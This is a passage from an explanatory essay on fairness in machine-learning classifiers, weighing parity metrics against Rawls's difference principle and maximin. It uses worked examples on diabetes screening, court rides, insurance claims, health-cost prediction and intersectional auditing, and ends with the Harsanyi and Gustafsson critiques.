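The extra images raised accuracy for the worse-served group by only about a fifth of a point, and the gap in true positive rates between the groups widened. The lower true positive rate also fell, so anyone who cares mainly about missed cases would not count this as progress. One of the seven older methods, which in effect learns a separate decision rule for each group, did better by that standard. It raised the lower true positive rate from 57% to 66% and the higher one from 72% to 76%, narrowing the gap from 15 points to 10. However, accuracy for the worse-served group fell by 0.6 points.

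Equality and the interests of the worst-off can also coincide. Zietlow and colleagues grouped people by sex and by the correct answer, then added images for the worst-performing of the four groups. That group's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the gap in true positive rates between the sexes fell from 22 percentage points to 12. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points. A regulator would have chosen this model over an ordinarily trained one whether the aim was equality or helping the worst-off.

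Hu and Chen (2019) approach the question with a proof in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*. They study a support vector machine, which draws a flat boundary through the data to separate the people it approves from those it rejects. A fairness constraint limits how closely group membership may be related to a person's position relative to the boundary. Hu and Chen tighten this limit step by step and track the effect on each person.

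Tightening a fairness limit sometimes makes the model fit its data less well without changing anyone's result. At other times it moves the decision boundary past someone, who may lose an approval that nobody else gains. Suppose a tighter limit reduced a lender's approval rate from 50% to 45% in group A and from 32% to 30% in group B. The gap would shrink from 18 points to 15, but both groups would get fewer loans. Hu and Chen prove that a decision-maker who always prefers the tighter limit will sometimes choose a model that is worse for both groups and for the model's owner. On the Adult data, each group's share of positive decisions rose and fell with no steady trend as the limit changed.

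The proof shows that tightening a constraint can hurt the disadvantaged group, but not that the group would be better off with no constraint. It also assumes that every approval is a benefit, and the limit is only a proxy for the gap that people care about. Still, the proof, the photographs, and the COMPAS test in which Diana and colleagues' equalizing algorithm raised every group's error together show that a smaller gap is not evidence that anyone has gained.

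### Diabetes tests and rides to court

In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) weigh the benefit of each decision against its drawbacks, using diabetes screening as an example. They estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 American patients from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity, using national survey data from 2011 to 2018. Earlier research suggests a screening test is worth its cost and trouble for patients whose risk is above 1.5%. The table shows the two groups that differ most.

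| | White patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a risk above 1.5% | 76% | 93% |
| Diabetics missed if everyone faces the 1.5% threshold | 1.7% | Under 0.1% |
| Threshold that equalizes screening rates | About 1% | About 2.5% |
| Threshold that equalizes false negative rates | 0.9% | 2.5% |

Either parity rule leaves some patients in both groups worse off. An Asian patient with a 2% risk misses a worthwhile test, while a white patient with a 1.2% risk gets one that is probably not worthwhile. As in Liang and Lu's hospital, the conflict arises because the groups' needs differ. Leaving race out of the model causes similar mistakes. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test, and about 9% of white patients would get a needless one.

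This verdict depends on counting needless tests as a harm. If only missed cases count, white patients are the worst-off group at first, and equalizing false negative rates helps them by lowering their rate from 1.7% to 0.7%. Minimizing the highest false negative rate would go further and require testing everyone. A Rawlsian who objects to parity here must therefore also object to applying maximin to false negatives.

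The other example concerns court dates. In the United States, people who miss one can be arrested and jailed for days or weeks, and many say they had no way to get there. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a city with 5,000 black and 5,000 white residents who are due in court, and $10,000 to spend on rides that cost $5 a mile. Black residents live farther from court on average, as they do in Boston, so their rides cost more. The plan that gets the most people to court produces 730 extra appearances but gives black residents only about 30% of the rides, while an equal split produces 710 extra appearances.

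The equal split results in 20 fewer court appearances overall, but it does not harm the people who live farther away. If a ride is equally effective for both groups, about 355 black residents get to court because of the equal split, compared with about 219 under the other plan. The number of white residents falls from about 511 to 355. The difference principle would also favor the equal split, at least if only these two plans were available. Parity is much easier to defend when the budget is fixed and whatever one group loses goes to the other.

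### Treating the people least likely to be ill

Parity can leave the worst-off worse off even when benefit is measured more realistically. In a simulation by Wilms and Heitz, a positive decision is worth 1 to some people and −1 to others. They compare this to a treatment that saves ill patients but has severe side effects for healthy ones. A patient with a 90% chance of being ill can expect to gain 0.8 from treatment, and one with a 20% chance can expect to lose 0.6. The hospital gains 1 for each ill patient it treats and loses 0.5 for each healthy one. If it ignored fairness, it would treat everyone with more than a one-third chance of being ill.

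Suppose the hospital wants to narrow the gap in average benefit between two groups with the least loss to itself. It first raises the threshold for the worse-off group, which spares some healthy people the side effects, and lowers the threshold for the better-off group until it treats the whole group, including people who are almost certainly healthy. This still leaves a gap of about 0.18. To narrow it further, the hospital stops treating the members of the better-off group who are most likely to be ill.

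The changes to the better-off group's treatment lower that group's average without raising the worse-off group's, so maximin would give the hospital no reason to make them. Under ordinary statistical parity, which counts every positive decision as equally good, the hospital would never prefer patients with a lower chance of being ill. The perverse rule appears only when someone combines equality with a measure on which treatment can do harm. The patients are invented, so the simulation cannot show how common such cases are.

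Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) argue that enforcing a fairness metric can harm the people it is meant to protect. Chen and colleagues' scenario, in which selection harms a third of the disadvantaged group, is one example.

### Reasons to care about the gap

Despite Goodhart's law, parity metrics can still be used more modestly, as a warning that something may be wrong. A large gap can come from poor data. Weerts and colleagues describe how women's records could show more late payments because clerks are more lenient with men about repayment deadlines, and how doctors may have underdiagnosed a disease in some groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention pulse oximeters, which overestimated blood oxygen in patients from ethnic minorities during the COVID-19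 pandemic and delayed their treatment. The 13-point gap in the 5/18 model is therefore a good reason to examine the data on group B, but not to replace the model with one that serves group B worse.

A stronger defense of requiring equality is that it gives companies a reason to improve their models. Suppose the law forbade selling the 5/18 model. Its maker could comply by adding mistakes about group A until both groups had an error rate of 18%, but group A may include most of its customers, and they would complain. Collecting better data on group B might then be cheaper. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that developers could level down temporarily for this purpose. A follower of the difference principle could accept it too, if group B's long-term gain was likely enough. But the tactic harms group A without helping group B unless someone has the means to improve the model and cannot profit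 from the degraded version.

Another defense is that equal treatment marks people as having equal standing. Two American cases that Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss show that levelling down does this only sometimes. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Everyone then had the same access, but the closure was an insult to black residents. In Benton County, Oregon, officials stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone while the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support.

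Equal rates are therefore not enough to secure equal standing, though a gap may still damage it. Rawls can account for this because his primary goods include the social bases of self-respect. If people in group B knew that a court was wrong about them more than three times as often as about group A, the humiliation might outweigh the benefit of fewer mistakes. The 25/25 model would be better for them only if avoiding that humiliation outweighed 70 additional mistakes per 1,000 people. None of these experiments measured self-respect, so supporters of parity would still have to show that the humiliation is that harmful.

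### A minimum standard for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints as a middle course. Designers set the lowest acceptable rate for any group, such as the share of cancers that a screening program must find, instead of requiring equal rates. They then choose the most accurate model that meets this minimum for every group. Making the better-served group worse off does not help meet the minimum, so designers have no reason to do it unless another group gains.

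They tested the idea on the Adult data by trying many combinations of thresholds for men and women and keeping those with the best trade-offs between accuracy and the lower of the two groups' positive prediction rates. As they raised the required minimum rate, women's rate rose until it reached men's, and then both rose together, so the gap closed without levelling down. However, this usually reduces accuracy more than ordinary parity does for the same reduction in the gap. More than three-quarters of the people in the data had a negative outcome, so a high minimum forces many wrong positive predictions. These results come from the training data, because results on new data were noisier.

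For the regulator with three models, the equivalent is a maximum error.

| Maximum error for any group | Models that pass |
|---|---|
| 22% | 10/20 and 5/18 |
| 19% | 5/18 |
| 15% | None |

A limit of 22% excludes the 25/25 model but allows the 10/20 model, which the difference principle would rule out. A limit of 18%, the lowest that any of the models can meet, amounts to maximin. Under a limit of 15%, the regulator must do without a model or demand a better one. This gives companies much the same incentive as parity does, without rewarding them for harming group A.

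The effect of a minimum standard depends on who sets it and what it covers. Zietlow and colleagues warn that a model can meet a minimum true positive rate by making many false positives, so a standard for cancer screening would also need to limit needless scans. A company that set its own standard could choose one it already met. Wilms and Heitz's method could help, because it can estimate which combinations of fairness and benefit to the decision-maker are attainable. It needs only an estimate of how the chances of success are distributed within each group, not a finished model. A regulator could use the method to check a company's claim that a higher standard is impossible.

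### Equal division as a benchmark

Rawls still gives equality a role. In *Justice as Fairness*, a late restatement of his theory, he measures the gains from social cooperation against an equal division of income and wealth. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) examines how much this benchmark can justify.

Rawls imagines a society that starts from equal shares and lowers taxes, passing through arrangements like those in the earlier example of workers and entrepreneurs. At first both classes gain, and Rawls thinks it would be irrational to stop while everyone could still do better. Once the workers have as much as they can get, further tax cuts help the entrepreneurs only at the workers' expense, and the difference principle amounts to an agreement not to make those cuts.

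By this reasoning, the 25/25 model is only a point of comparison, because both groups do better under the 10/20 model and better still under the 5/18 model.

Otsuka objects that the benchmark does not explain why people should stop at a choice like the 5/18 model. Suppose a fourth model has errors of 1% for group A and 20% for group B. It meets the benchmark because both groups still do better than under the 25/25 model. If the groups are the same size, its average error is 10.5%, compared with 11.5% for the 5/18 model. The 5/18 model seems the natural stopping place only if people move away from equality in small steps and refuse any step that hurts someone. But people don't have to choose tax rates or models step by step, so the regulator can compare the fourth model directly with the 25/25 model.

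Otsuka thinks a better argument for the difference principle concerns what people could justify to one another. Under the 5/18 model, group A already has far fewer errors than group B. The fourth model would reduce group A's error further by raising group B's from 18% to 20%, and it is hard to see how group A could justify this to group B. This argument compares the groups with each other and each group with how it could have done, and it does not need an equal division as a starting point. Otsuka notes that Rawls had said in *A Theory of Justice* that applying the difference principle does not depend on knowing how well off people would be under equality.

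The benchmark still affects who has to justify a gap. Suppose the company behind the 5/18 model could cut group B's error from 18% to 8% by collecting better records, with no change for group A. Ten of the 13 points in the gap would then help neither group, so both parity and the difference principle would count against keeping them. If equality is the starting point, the company has to show that it could not serve group B better, and group B does not have to prove neglect. A low error for group A is no evidence that the company did all it could for group B.

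## Who the least advantaged are and what should be measured

The regulator who had to choose between three models assumed that group B was the less advantaged group and that a model's error on a group shows how well the model serves it. Maximin cannot establish either assumption. *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) separates the measure in a theory of justice, which is the benefit or burden being assessed, from the rule for distributing it. Maximin is only a rule, so it can select a different model if the measure or the list of people being compared changes.

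### The worst-served and the worst-off

Rawls identifies the least advantaged by the primary goods they can expect over their lives, while minimax group fairness picks out the group with the highest error under a particular model. If a lender's model errs more often about self-employed consultants, whose income varies from month to month, than about cleaners on a steady low wage, minimax fairness picks out the consultants, even though the cleaners may expect fewer primary goods over their lives.

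| | Error, consultants | Error, cleaners |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24% | 12% |
| Minimax training | 18% | 17% |

Minimax training helps the consultants, who are much richer, but causes five more mistakes per 100 cleaners. If those mistakes harm the cleaners, the difference principle counts against the change. The gap between the groups has almost closed, so someone who judged by parity would also approve of the change.

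Buijsman concludes that auditors should look separately at people of low socioeconomic status. Fairness research has mostly compared groups by race, gender and similar traits because it grew out of concerns about discrimination. Those groups only partly overlap with the poor.

### How wide to draw the group

Rawls called the difference principle a "limited aggregative principle". Gains and losses within the least advantaged group can be added up, and only the group as a whole has priority over everyone else. Rawls thought any cutoff for the group, such as half the median income, would be somewhat ad hoc. Many writers read the principle as leximin, which always puts the single lowest position first, but Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006) point out in *Who are the least advantaged?* that Rawls did not intend this.

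One cutoff of this kind defines the least advantaged as those with less than the average. Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that most such cutoffs lead back to something close to leximin. They assume that one arrangement is more just than another if nobody who is in the least advantaged group under either arrangement does worse and at least one of them does better, and that these judgments never form a cycle.

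| Arrangement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average | Least advantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 12 | 18 | 14 | 1 and 2 |
| Y | 9 | 20 | 22 | 17 | 1 |
| Z | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10.7 | 1 |

X is more just than Z because persons 1 and 2 both get more. Z is more just than Y because person 1, the only one below average in either arrangement, gets 10 instead of 9. Y therefore cannot be more just than X, although someone who adds up gains might prefer Y because person 1 has 3 points fewer than in X while person 2 has 8 more. Similar chains of comparisons exist for any cutoff at or below the mean or median, as long as the people at the very bottom fall below the cutoff in both arrangements.

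Tungodden and Vallentyne prefer to count each person's benefits only up to a cutoff set a fixed distance above the lowest level. If the distance is 5, benefits of 1, 5 and 10 have a cutoff of 6 and a total of 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Benefits of 2, 2 and 10 have a cutoff of 7 and a total of 2 + 2 + 7 = 11. The first arrangement ranks higher even though its lowest benefit is smaller. A drawback is that the two arrangements have different cutoffs. When they tried using the same cutoff for both arrangements in each comparison, the rankings could form a cycle, and they don't know whether any version avoids this without returning to something like leximin.

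In machine learning, how broadly the least advantaged group is defined matters most when groups differ in size. Suppose a model has an error rate of 20% for a group of 100 people and 18% for a group of 10,000, and retraining would bring both to 19%. Minimax favors retraining because it lowers the highest error rate, even though it prevents one mistake in the small group and causes 100 in the large one. If everyone within five percentage points of the highest error rate counted as least advantaged, both groups would be included, and the original model would be preferred because it makes fewer mistakes in total.

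### Refused insurance claims

In 2021 Franke gave an example in which the choice of who counts as least advantaged decides whether insurance should exist at all. A mutual insurance company, which its policyholders own, uses a model to approve or refuse claims. Of its 1,000 policyholders, 50 each lose property worth $10,000, and ten others make false claims. The model approves 45 honest claims and two false ones, so the premium has to be 47 × $10,000 / 1,000 = $470.

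| Policyholders | Number | With insurance | Without insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | 940 | −$470 | $0 |
| Honest claim, paid | 45 | −$470 | −$10,000 |
| Honest claim, refused | 5 | −$10,470 | −$10,000 |
| False claim, paid | 2 | +$9,530 | $0 |
| False claim, refused | 8 | −$470 | $0 |

The five people whose honest claims are refused bear the whole loss and get nothing for their premiums. If they are the least advantaged, the difference principle favors abolishing the insurance, because each of them would then save $470. The same is true of any realistic model, since one wrongly refused claim is enough to lead to this conclusion.

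Franke's solution is to compare only the people who make no claim and those whose claims the model classifies correctly. All of them end up paying $470, which they prefer to the risk of losing $10,000, since they chose to buy insurance. He notes that Rawls considered bad luck only "within the normal range" when defining the least fortunate group. But this solution leaves out the people whose honest claims the company wrongly refuses. If the company refused 20 honest claims instead of five, the premium would fall to $320, and everyone left in the comparison would be better off.

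It seems better to include every policyholder and ask what a typical one can expect, as Rawls does with social positions. Before any losses occur, each person has a 5% chance of an uncovered $10,000 loss without insurance and a 0.5% chance with it. Insurance is then easy to defend, and so is a model that refuses fewer honest claims. The conclusion changes if the wrongful refusals follow a pattern. Suppose all five refused claimants belong to a group of 100 policyholders who speak little English, and nobody else in that group had a loss. The group has paid $47,000 in premiums and received nothing. Belonging to it is much more like a social position than bad luck, so a follower of Rawls should object to the insurance as it stands.

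Franke also raises the problem of people whom the model never scores. Rawls's principles are for a whole society, so he does not have to decide whose interests count, but a model's designers do. A risk score for defendants also affects taxpayers and possible victims of crime, and a hiring model affects the applicants' future colleagues and the company's customers. The least advantaged may be among these people. In the earlier hiring example, they were unskilled workers who had not applied for the job, so an audit of the applicants would have missed them. Including everyone a model affects would bring the comparison closer to Rawls, but effects on people outside the data are much harder to estimate.

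### Four positions instead of two

The conflict between welfare and equalised odds in Liang and Lu's hospital example also depends on whom one compares. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B need the treatment, as before, applying maximin to the two groups' averages leaves every ill patient in group B untreated.

The following calculation extends the example and is not in Liang and Lu's paper. It divides each group into patients who need the treatment and patients who don't. If the hospital, which knows only each patient's group, treats a share q_A of group A and q_B of group B, the chances of getting the right decision are

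- q_A for patients in group A who need treatment, and 1 − q_A for those who don't
- q_B for patients in group B who need treatment, and 1 − q_B for those who don't

The two chances in each group add up to 1, so the lower one cannot exceed 0.5. Maximin over all four positions therefore requires q_A = q_B = 0.5. The hospital treats a random half of each group, which satisfies equalised odds.

The conflict disappears because equalised odds already compares people by group and need. Once maximin uses the same four positions, ill and healthy people in each group, a rule that gives some of them no chance of the right decision becomes the worst possible rule. Replacing that rule lowers accuracy from 0.8 to 0.5. Among 1,000 patients, 50 ill people in group B gain treatment and 50 healthy people in group A avoid it, but 200 ill people in group A lose treatment and 200 healthy people in group B get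 it needlessly.

A hospital that cared only about the ill would reach a third answer.

| Positions compared | What maximin selects | Lowest position | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two groups | Treat all of A and none of B | 0.8 | 80% |
| Ill and healthy people in each group | Treat a random half of each group | 0.5 | 50% |
| Ill people in each group | Treat everyone | 1 | 50% |

The agreement between maximin and equalised odds is also fragile. Suppose the hospital gets a perfect diagnostic test that works only for group B. It can then make the right decision for everyone in B, but the best it can guarantee people in A is still a 0.5 chance of the right decision. Under leximin over the four positions, the hospital should use the test. Equalised odds rules this out because the true positive rate would be 100% in B and 50% in A. The hospital could comply only by levelling down,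 treating a randomly chosen half of group B as well.

Rawls would probably not accept four positions here, because needing a treatment once is not a lifelong position in society. Someone choosing a rule before falling ill would also prefer an 80% chance of the right decision to a 50% chance. Even so, it is hard to tell ill patients in group B that they have no claim because most people in their group are healthy.

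### Which mistake matters most

Buijsman proposes that designers work out which kind of mistake most affects the welfare of the worst-off and concentrate on the metric that measures it. For loans, he chooses false positives, where a loan is approved for someone who cannot repay it, because these can leave people in debt. Other researchers had suggested measuring the total value of approved loans and the share of black applicants refused, but both figures could improve while many borrowers defaulted.

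He expects false negatives to matter more than false positives in lung cancer diagnosis. A false positive may lead to harmful treatment, but doctors can usually check it first, whereas a missed cancer can delay treatment the patient needs. He says that data on patients' health should settle the question. He would accept fewer correct diagnoses overall if the worst-off group got better care as a result.

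In the medical case, the worst-off could be either the sickest patients or the poorest. Buijsman sees arguments for both but chooses the poorest, because Rawls was concerned with people's position in society as a whole. Treating the sickest first might still be best for the poor, since they get ill too.

A single metric can mislead even if it is measured for the right group. Suppose a bad loan harms a poor applicant three times as much as a wrongful refusal, but the model makes five bad loans and 20 wrongful refusals. If each refusal counts as one unit of harm, the refusals do 20 units of harm in total and the bad loans do 15. Once someone has estimated how much each mistake matters, adding up the harms would be simpler than tracking only the most serious kind. Buijsman comes close to this view when he says the final choice should depend on the net effect on the worst-off.

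### Predicting costs instead of illness

Error rates also depend on what the model tries to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that American health systems use to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would raise black patients' share of those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

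The program predicted health care costs rather than illness. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that unequal access to care makes white people more likely to seek treatment, so their care costs more than that of equally sick patients from racial minorities. Among patients the program rated as very high-risk, black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients.

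An ordinary audit could have missed all this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the program predicted costs equally well for black and white patients. It would therefore have satisfied equal accuracy, and minimax training would have had little to correct. Even perfect cost predictions would not have helped. If two patients are equally ill but the health system spends $10,000 a year on one and $6,000 on the other, a model that predicts both figures exactly will still rank the first patient higher.

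The researchers then trained a new version on patients' health data, which reduced the bias by 84%, according to PBS's *widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased*. Changing what the model predicted did far more than choosing between parity and maximin could have done while the model kept predicting costs. But a count of diagnosed illnesses will still understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, who may be the worst-off patients.

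### Primary goods and capabilities

Illness is closer than spending to what patients care about, but the economist Amartya Sen's objection to Rawls goes further. In a 1979 lecture, he argued that measures like primary goods count what people have and overlook "what these good things do to human beings". Two people may have the same income and rights, but if one has a disability that is expensive to live with, that person can do less with them. Sen would measure capabilities, which are people's real opportunities to be and do things they value, such as being well nourished or getting to work.

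Lundgard applies this to hiring websites that send applicants timed tests. Suppose a program sends tests to the same share of blind and sighted applicants, or even favors blind applicants. Many blind people use screen readers, software that turns text into speech or braille, and the tests often do not work with them. Time limits can add to the disadvantage, since navigating a website may take longer with a screen reader. Sending blind applicants more tests will not get them jobs if they cannot complete the tests. A capability measure would count how many qualified applicants can finish the test, which would direct the company toward fixing the website.

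Lundgard makes a similar point about the autocomplete systems that Hashimoto and colleagues trained for African-American English. Nobody had asked speakers of the dialect whether they wanted more accurate predictions. Some might welcome them, while others might feel the software was stereotyping them.

A defender could reply that Rawls never proposed accuracy, or the number of tests received, as a measure of justice. Lundgard accepts this and says that primary goods are much broader than the measures in machine learning, but leaves open whether Rawls's theory is flawed or only misapplied. The criticism of error rates holds either way. Giving disabled people a larger share of primary goods may not answer Sen's objection, because money does not remove an employer's prejudice or make a website accessible.

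Maximin needs a ranking, and the difficulty of ranking groups by capabilities is a serious drawback. If one group scores 8 for income and 3 for mobility, and another scores 5 and 7, it is unclear which is worse off until someone decides how much mobility is worth relative to income. Lundgard reports that the philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Thomas Pogge, who disagree about Rawls, agree that the difference principle requires a definite ranking. Rawls's index of primary goods has a milder form of the problem, since it also combines several things. Lundgard would have the people affected help choose the capabilities through a democratic process. That could make the weights more legitimate, but it would take longer than looking up an error rate, and the public might find the result harder to check.

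### Overlapping groups and small samples

A model can work well for women and for black people but badly for black women. To find such failures, an auditor has to examine combinations of traits, and the number of combinations grows quickly as traits are added. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three yes-or-no traits, one trait with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities produce 2,592 groups, most of which would have very few members in any dataset.

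Small groups are especially troublesome for maximin because it looks for the highest error. Suppose there are 100 groups of ten people, and the model's true error rate is 10% for all of them. There is about a 72% chance that at least one group will show an error rate of 40% or more by luck. Minimax training would then concentrate on a group that has no special problem. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) suggests calculating the smallest disparity detectable in a group of a given size, so that auditors know when they have too little data to detect unfairness.

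One common solution is to multiply each group's disparity by its share of the population and require the result to stay below a limit. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups, which may include the most disadvantaged people. If the limit is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, since the model could be wrong about every member and still pass. The metric also discourages companies from collecting more data. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The weighted disparity is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, which passes. If the company collects more data and the group's share rises to 2%, the weighted disparity becomes 0.014, and the same model fails.

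Himmelreich and colleagues would instead set a minimum level of performance and account for uncertainty. An "optimist" presumes that the model is fair and rejects it only if some group's accuracy is clearly below the minimum. A "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair and approves it only if every group's accuracy is clearly above the minimum. The table applies their formula to one group at a time, with a minimum accuracy of 70%.

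| Group size | Observed accuracy | Plausible range | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60% | 44–76% | Pass | Fail |
| 25 | 80% | 67–93% | Pass | Fail |
| 1,000 | 60% | 57–63% | Fail | Fail |
| 1,000 | 80% | 78–82% | Pass | Pass |

The two tests differ only for small groups. The pessimist's test is usually safer for the worst-off because it gives a company a reason to collect more data on them. But with thousands of groups, every model might fail it, including one that would help everyone.

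Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, cite Rawls as their reason for focusing on the most disadvantaged combination of traits. Their program trains a model, finds the group with the largest fairness violation, adds a constraint for that group and retrains the model. In one census dataset, 138,554 people could be divided into about 56 million overlapping groups, but the program needed constraints for only about ten of them on average. The loss of accuracy across their five datasets was modest.

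This makes the search practical, but it does not find Rawls's least advantaged group. Němeček and colleagues weight each disparity by the group's size, so their method has the weakness that Himmelreich and colleagues describe. The method also ignores the direction of the disparity. A group with far fewer false positives than average counts as treated just as unfairly as one with far more, so the group the program singles out could be the one the model treats best.

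Dividing people by income and wealth, as Rawls suggests, would avoid most of the statistical difficulty, because the poorest fifth of a population is a large enough group for an auditor to estimate a model's effect on it fairly precisely. But the average result for the poor could look good even if the model failed poor people with disabilities, so the auditor would still have to examine subgroups, using whatever data are available.

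## Whether people behind a veil of ignorance would choose maximin

The veil-of-ignorance argument for minimax training assumes that people who did not know their own group would choose maximin. Many economists and philosophers doubt that they would. Rawls defended a similar claim, but only for the choice of a society's basic principles, and he set conditions that few other choices meet.

### Rawls's three conditions

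Rawls did not recommend maximin for every uncertain choice. He thought it became reasonable when a situation had three features:

1. The person choosing has no reliable way to estimate how likely each outcome is.
2. They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls argued that the original position has, to a very high degree, all three features that make maximin reasonable. The veil hides what kind of society people live in as well as their place in it, so they have no basis for estimating probabilities. His two principles would give them basic liberties, fair opportunities and an adequate income, which leaves little reason to gamble for more. Utilitarianism might, under some conditions, justify serfdom or other serious losses of liberty, and Rawls thought it unwise to risk that in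 a choice that is final and binds one's descendants.

Rawls gives an example of how badly maximin can do when its conditions don't hold. Suppose one option pays either 0 or 1,000 and another pays either 0.001 or 1. Maximin selects the second option because its worst payoff is higher, and Rawls agrees that this is irrational with large enough numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the choice could still be rational for someone who needed the 0.001 to stay alive. The second and third conditions hold for that person, because nothing the first option pays is worth the risk of death.

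Rawls later decided that the first condition mattered least. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also used maximin mainly to defend the basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Suppose a rival to his principles also guarantees those, along with a social minimum, and maximizes average utility above that minimum. Nobody then risks an intolerable outcome, so maximin is no longer a rational strategy, even in the original position. The difference principle needs separate support against this rival. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) gave reasons for the principle that do not depend on the maximin rule, and called the principle and the rule "very different things".

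Engineers who cite the veil of ignorance to support minimax training therefore rely on maximin reasoning to justify the difference principle, the part of Rawls's theory where he relied on that reasoning least.

### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, describes someone living in New York who must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Maximin selects the New York job however small the risk of a crash and however much better the Chicago job is, and the same reasoning would stop anyone from ever crossing a street.

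Harsanyi argues that people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the society with the highest expected utility, and therefore the highest average utility. Suppose that in one society of ten, nine people have a utility of 60 and one has 20, while in another society everyone has 25. Harsanyi would choose the first because its average is 56 rather than 25, and a follower of maximin would choose the second because its worst-off person has 25 rather than 20.

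Rawls objects that people behind the veil have no evidence for equal chances, or for any other probabilities. Harsanyi answers that people's choices imply probabilities even if they decline to state any. If someone can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, their choice reveals which result they think is at least as likely as the other. In the same way, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were nearly certain, which is harder to justify than equal chances. Rawls's later emphasis on the second and third conditions weakens this reply, because even someone who accepts equal chances might refuse to gamble their freedom of conscience on them.

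Harsanyi also argues directly against the difference principle, using an example in which two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. Patient A is otherwise healthy, while patient B has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months of life. Harsanyi says that the difference principle would require giving the drug to B, who is less fortunate, even though it would do more good for A.

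That verdict depends on how one measures advantage. If both patients are 40 and only length of life counts, whoever goes without the drug dies at 40 and is the worst-off. Maximin ranks the two options equally, and leximin favors giving the drug to A, who would live much longer than B. The drug goes to B only if cancer makes him the worse-off patient no matter who receives it. Another of Harsanyi's examples avoids this difficulty. A society can pay either for advanced teaching for a gifted mathematician or for training that would help a person with a severe intellectual disability very slightly. The person with the disability is worse off either way, so the difference principle favors the training.

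Rawls considered a similar worry, that the justice of a billion-dollar gain for the rich might depend on whether the poor gained or lost a penny. He replied that such cases do not arise in a real economy that respects his other principles, because the prospects of people at the top and bottom tend to rise together. He also said that his principles were not meant for dividing particular goods among particular people.

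Harsanyi's examples are a more serious objection to maximin in software than to Rawls, because neither reply works well for algorithms. A program that allocates scarce drugs does divide particular goods among particular people. Minimax training can also produce lopsided exchanges, as in the earlier example where preventing one mistake in a small group caused 100 in a large one.

### Gustafsson's coin toss

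In *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Gustafsson (2018) tries to refute Rawls without assuming that people have an equal chance of being anyone. He imagines a society of two people, Alice and Bob, who could also stand for two halves of a larger one. People behind the veil do not know how likely they are to be either, but they may know about ordinary risks that the society faces, such as the toss of a fair coin.

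Suppose that one arrangement gives Alice 5 and Bob 1, or the reverse, depending on a fair coin toss, while another gives them 2 each. If the difference principle applied only to final outcomes, it would favor the second arrangement because its minimum is higher, even though both people can expect 3 under the first. Rawls avoids this problem by comparing people's expectations, but Gustafsson's main case is meant to defeat that version too. In Gustafsson's case, the society can choose arrangement B at once, or try A and reconsider after the toss.

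| Plan | Alice | Bob | Expected by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose B at once | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Choose A and keep it | 9 or 1 | 1 or 9 | 5 |
| Choose A, then switch to B after the toss | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At the start, the difference principle favors A because Alice and Bob can each expect 5. After the toss, one of them has 9 and the other has 1, so the principle favors switching to B, which by then gives only 3 each. A society that foresaw this switch would choose B at once and get 4 each. Alice and Bob could each have expected 5 if the society had kept A whatever happened, and people behind the veil can work this out without knowing which of the two they are.

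The society could promise at the start never to revise A, but Gustafsson objects that such a promise gives special importance to one moment, and people behind the veil do not know when they are choosing. Generations also overlap, so a later one could ask why it should be bound by an earlier one's starting point.

The case resembles that of Franke's two committees, which lowered both totals by applying maximin separately, except that here a single society lowers its own total over time. A developer could cause the same kind of loss by retraining a model whenever a new group fell behind, if each change made the model slightly worse for everyone.

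In *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019) reply that Gustafsson begs the question in favor of utilitarianism by assuming that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group. They also argue that his cases violate the fairness conditions of the original position, where impartiality takes precedence over rationality.

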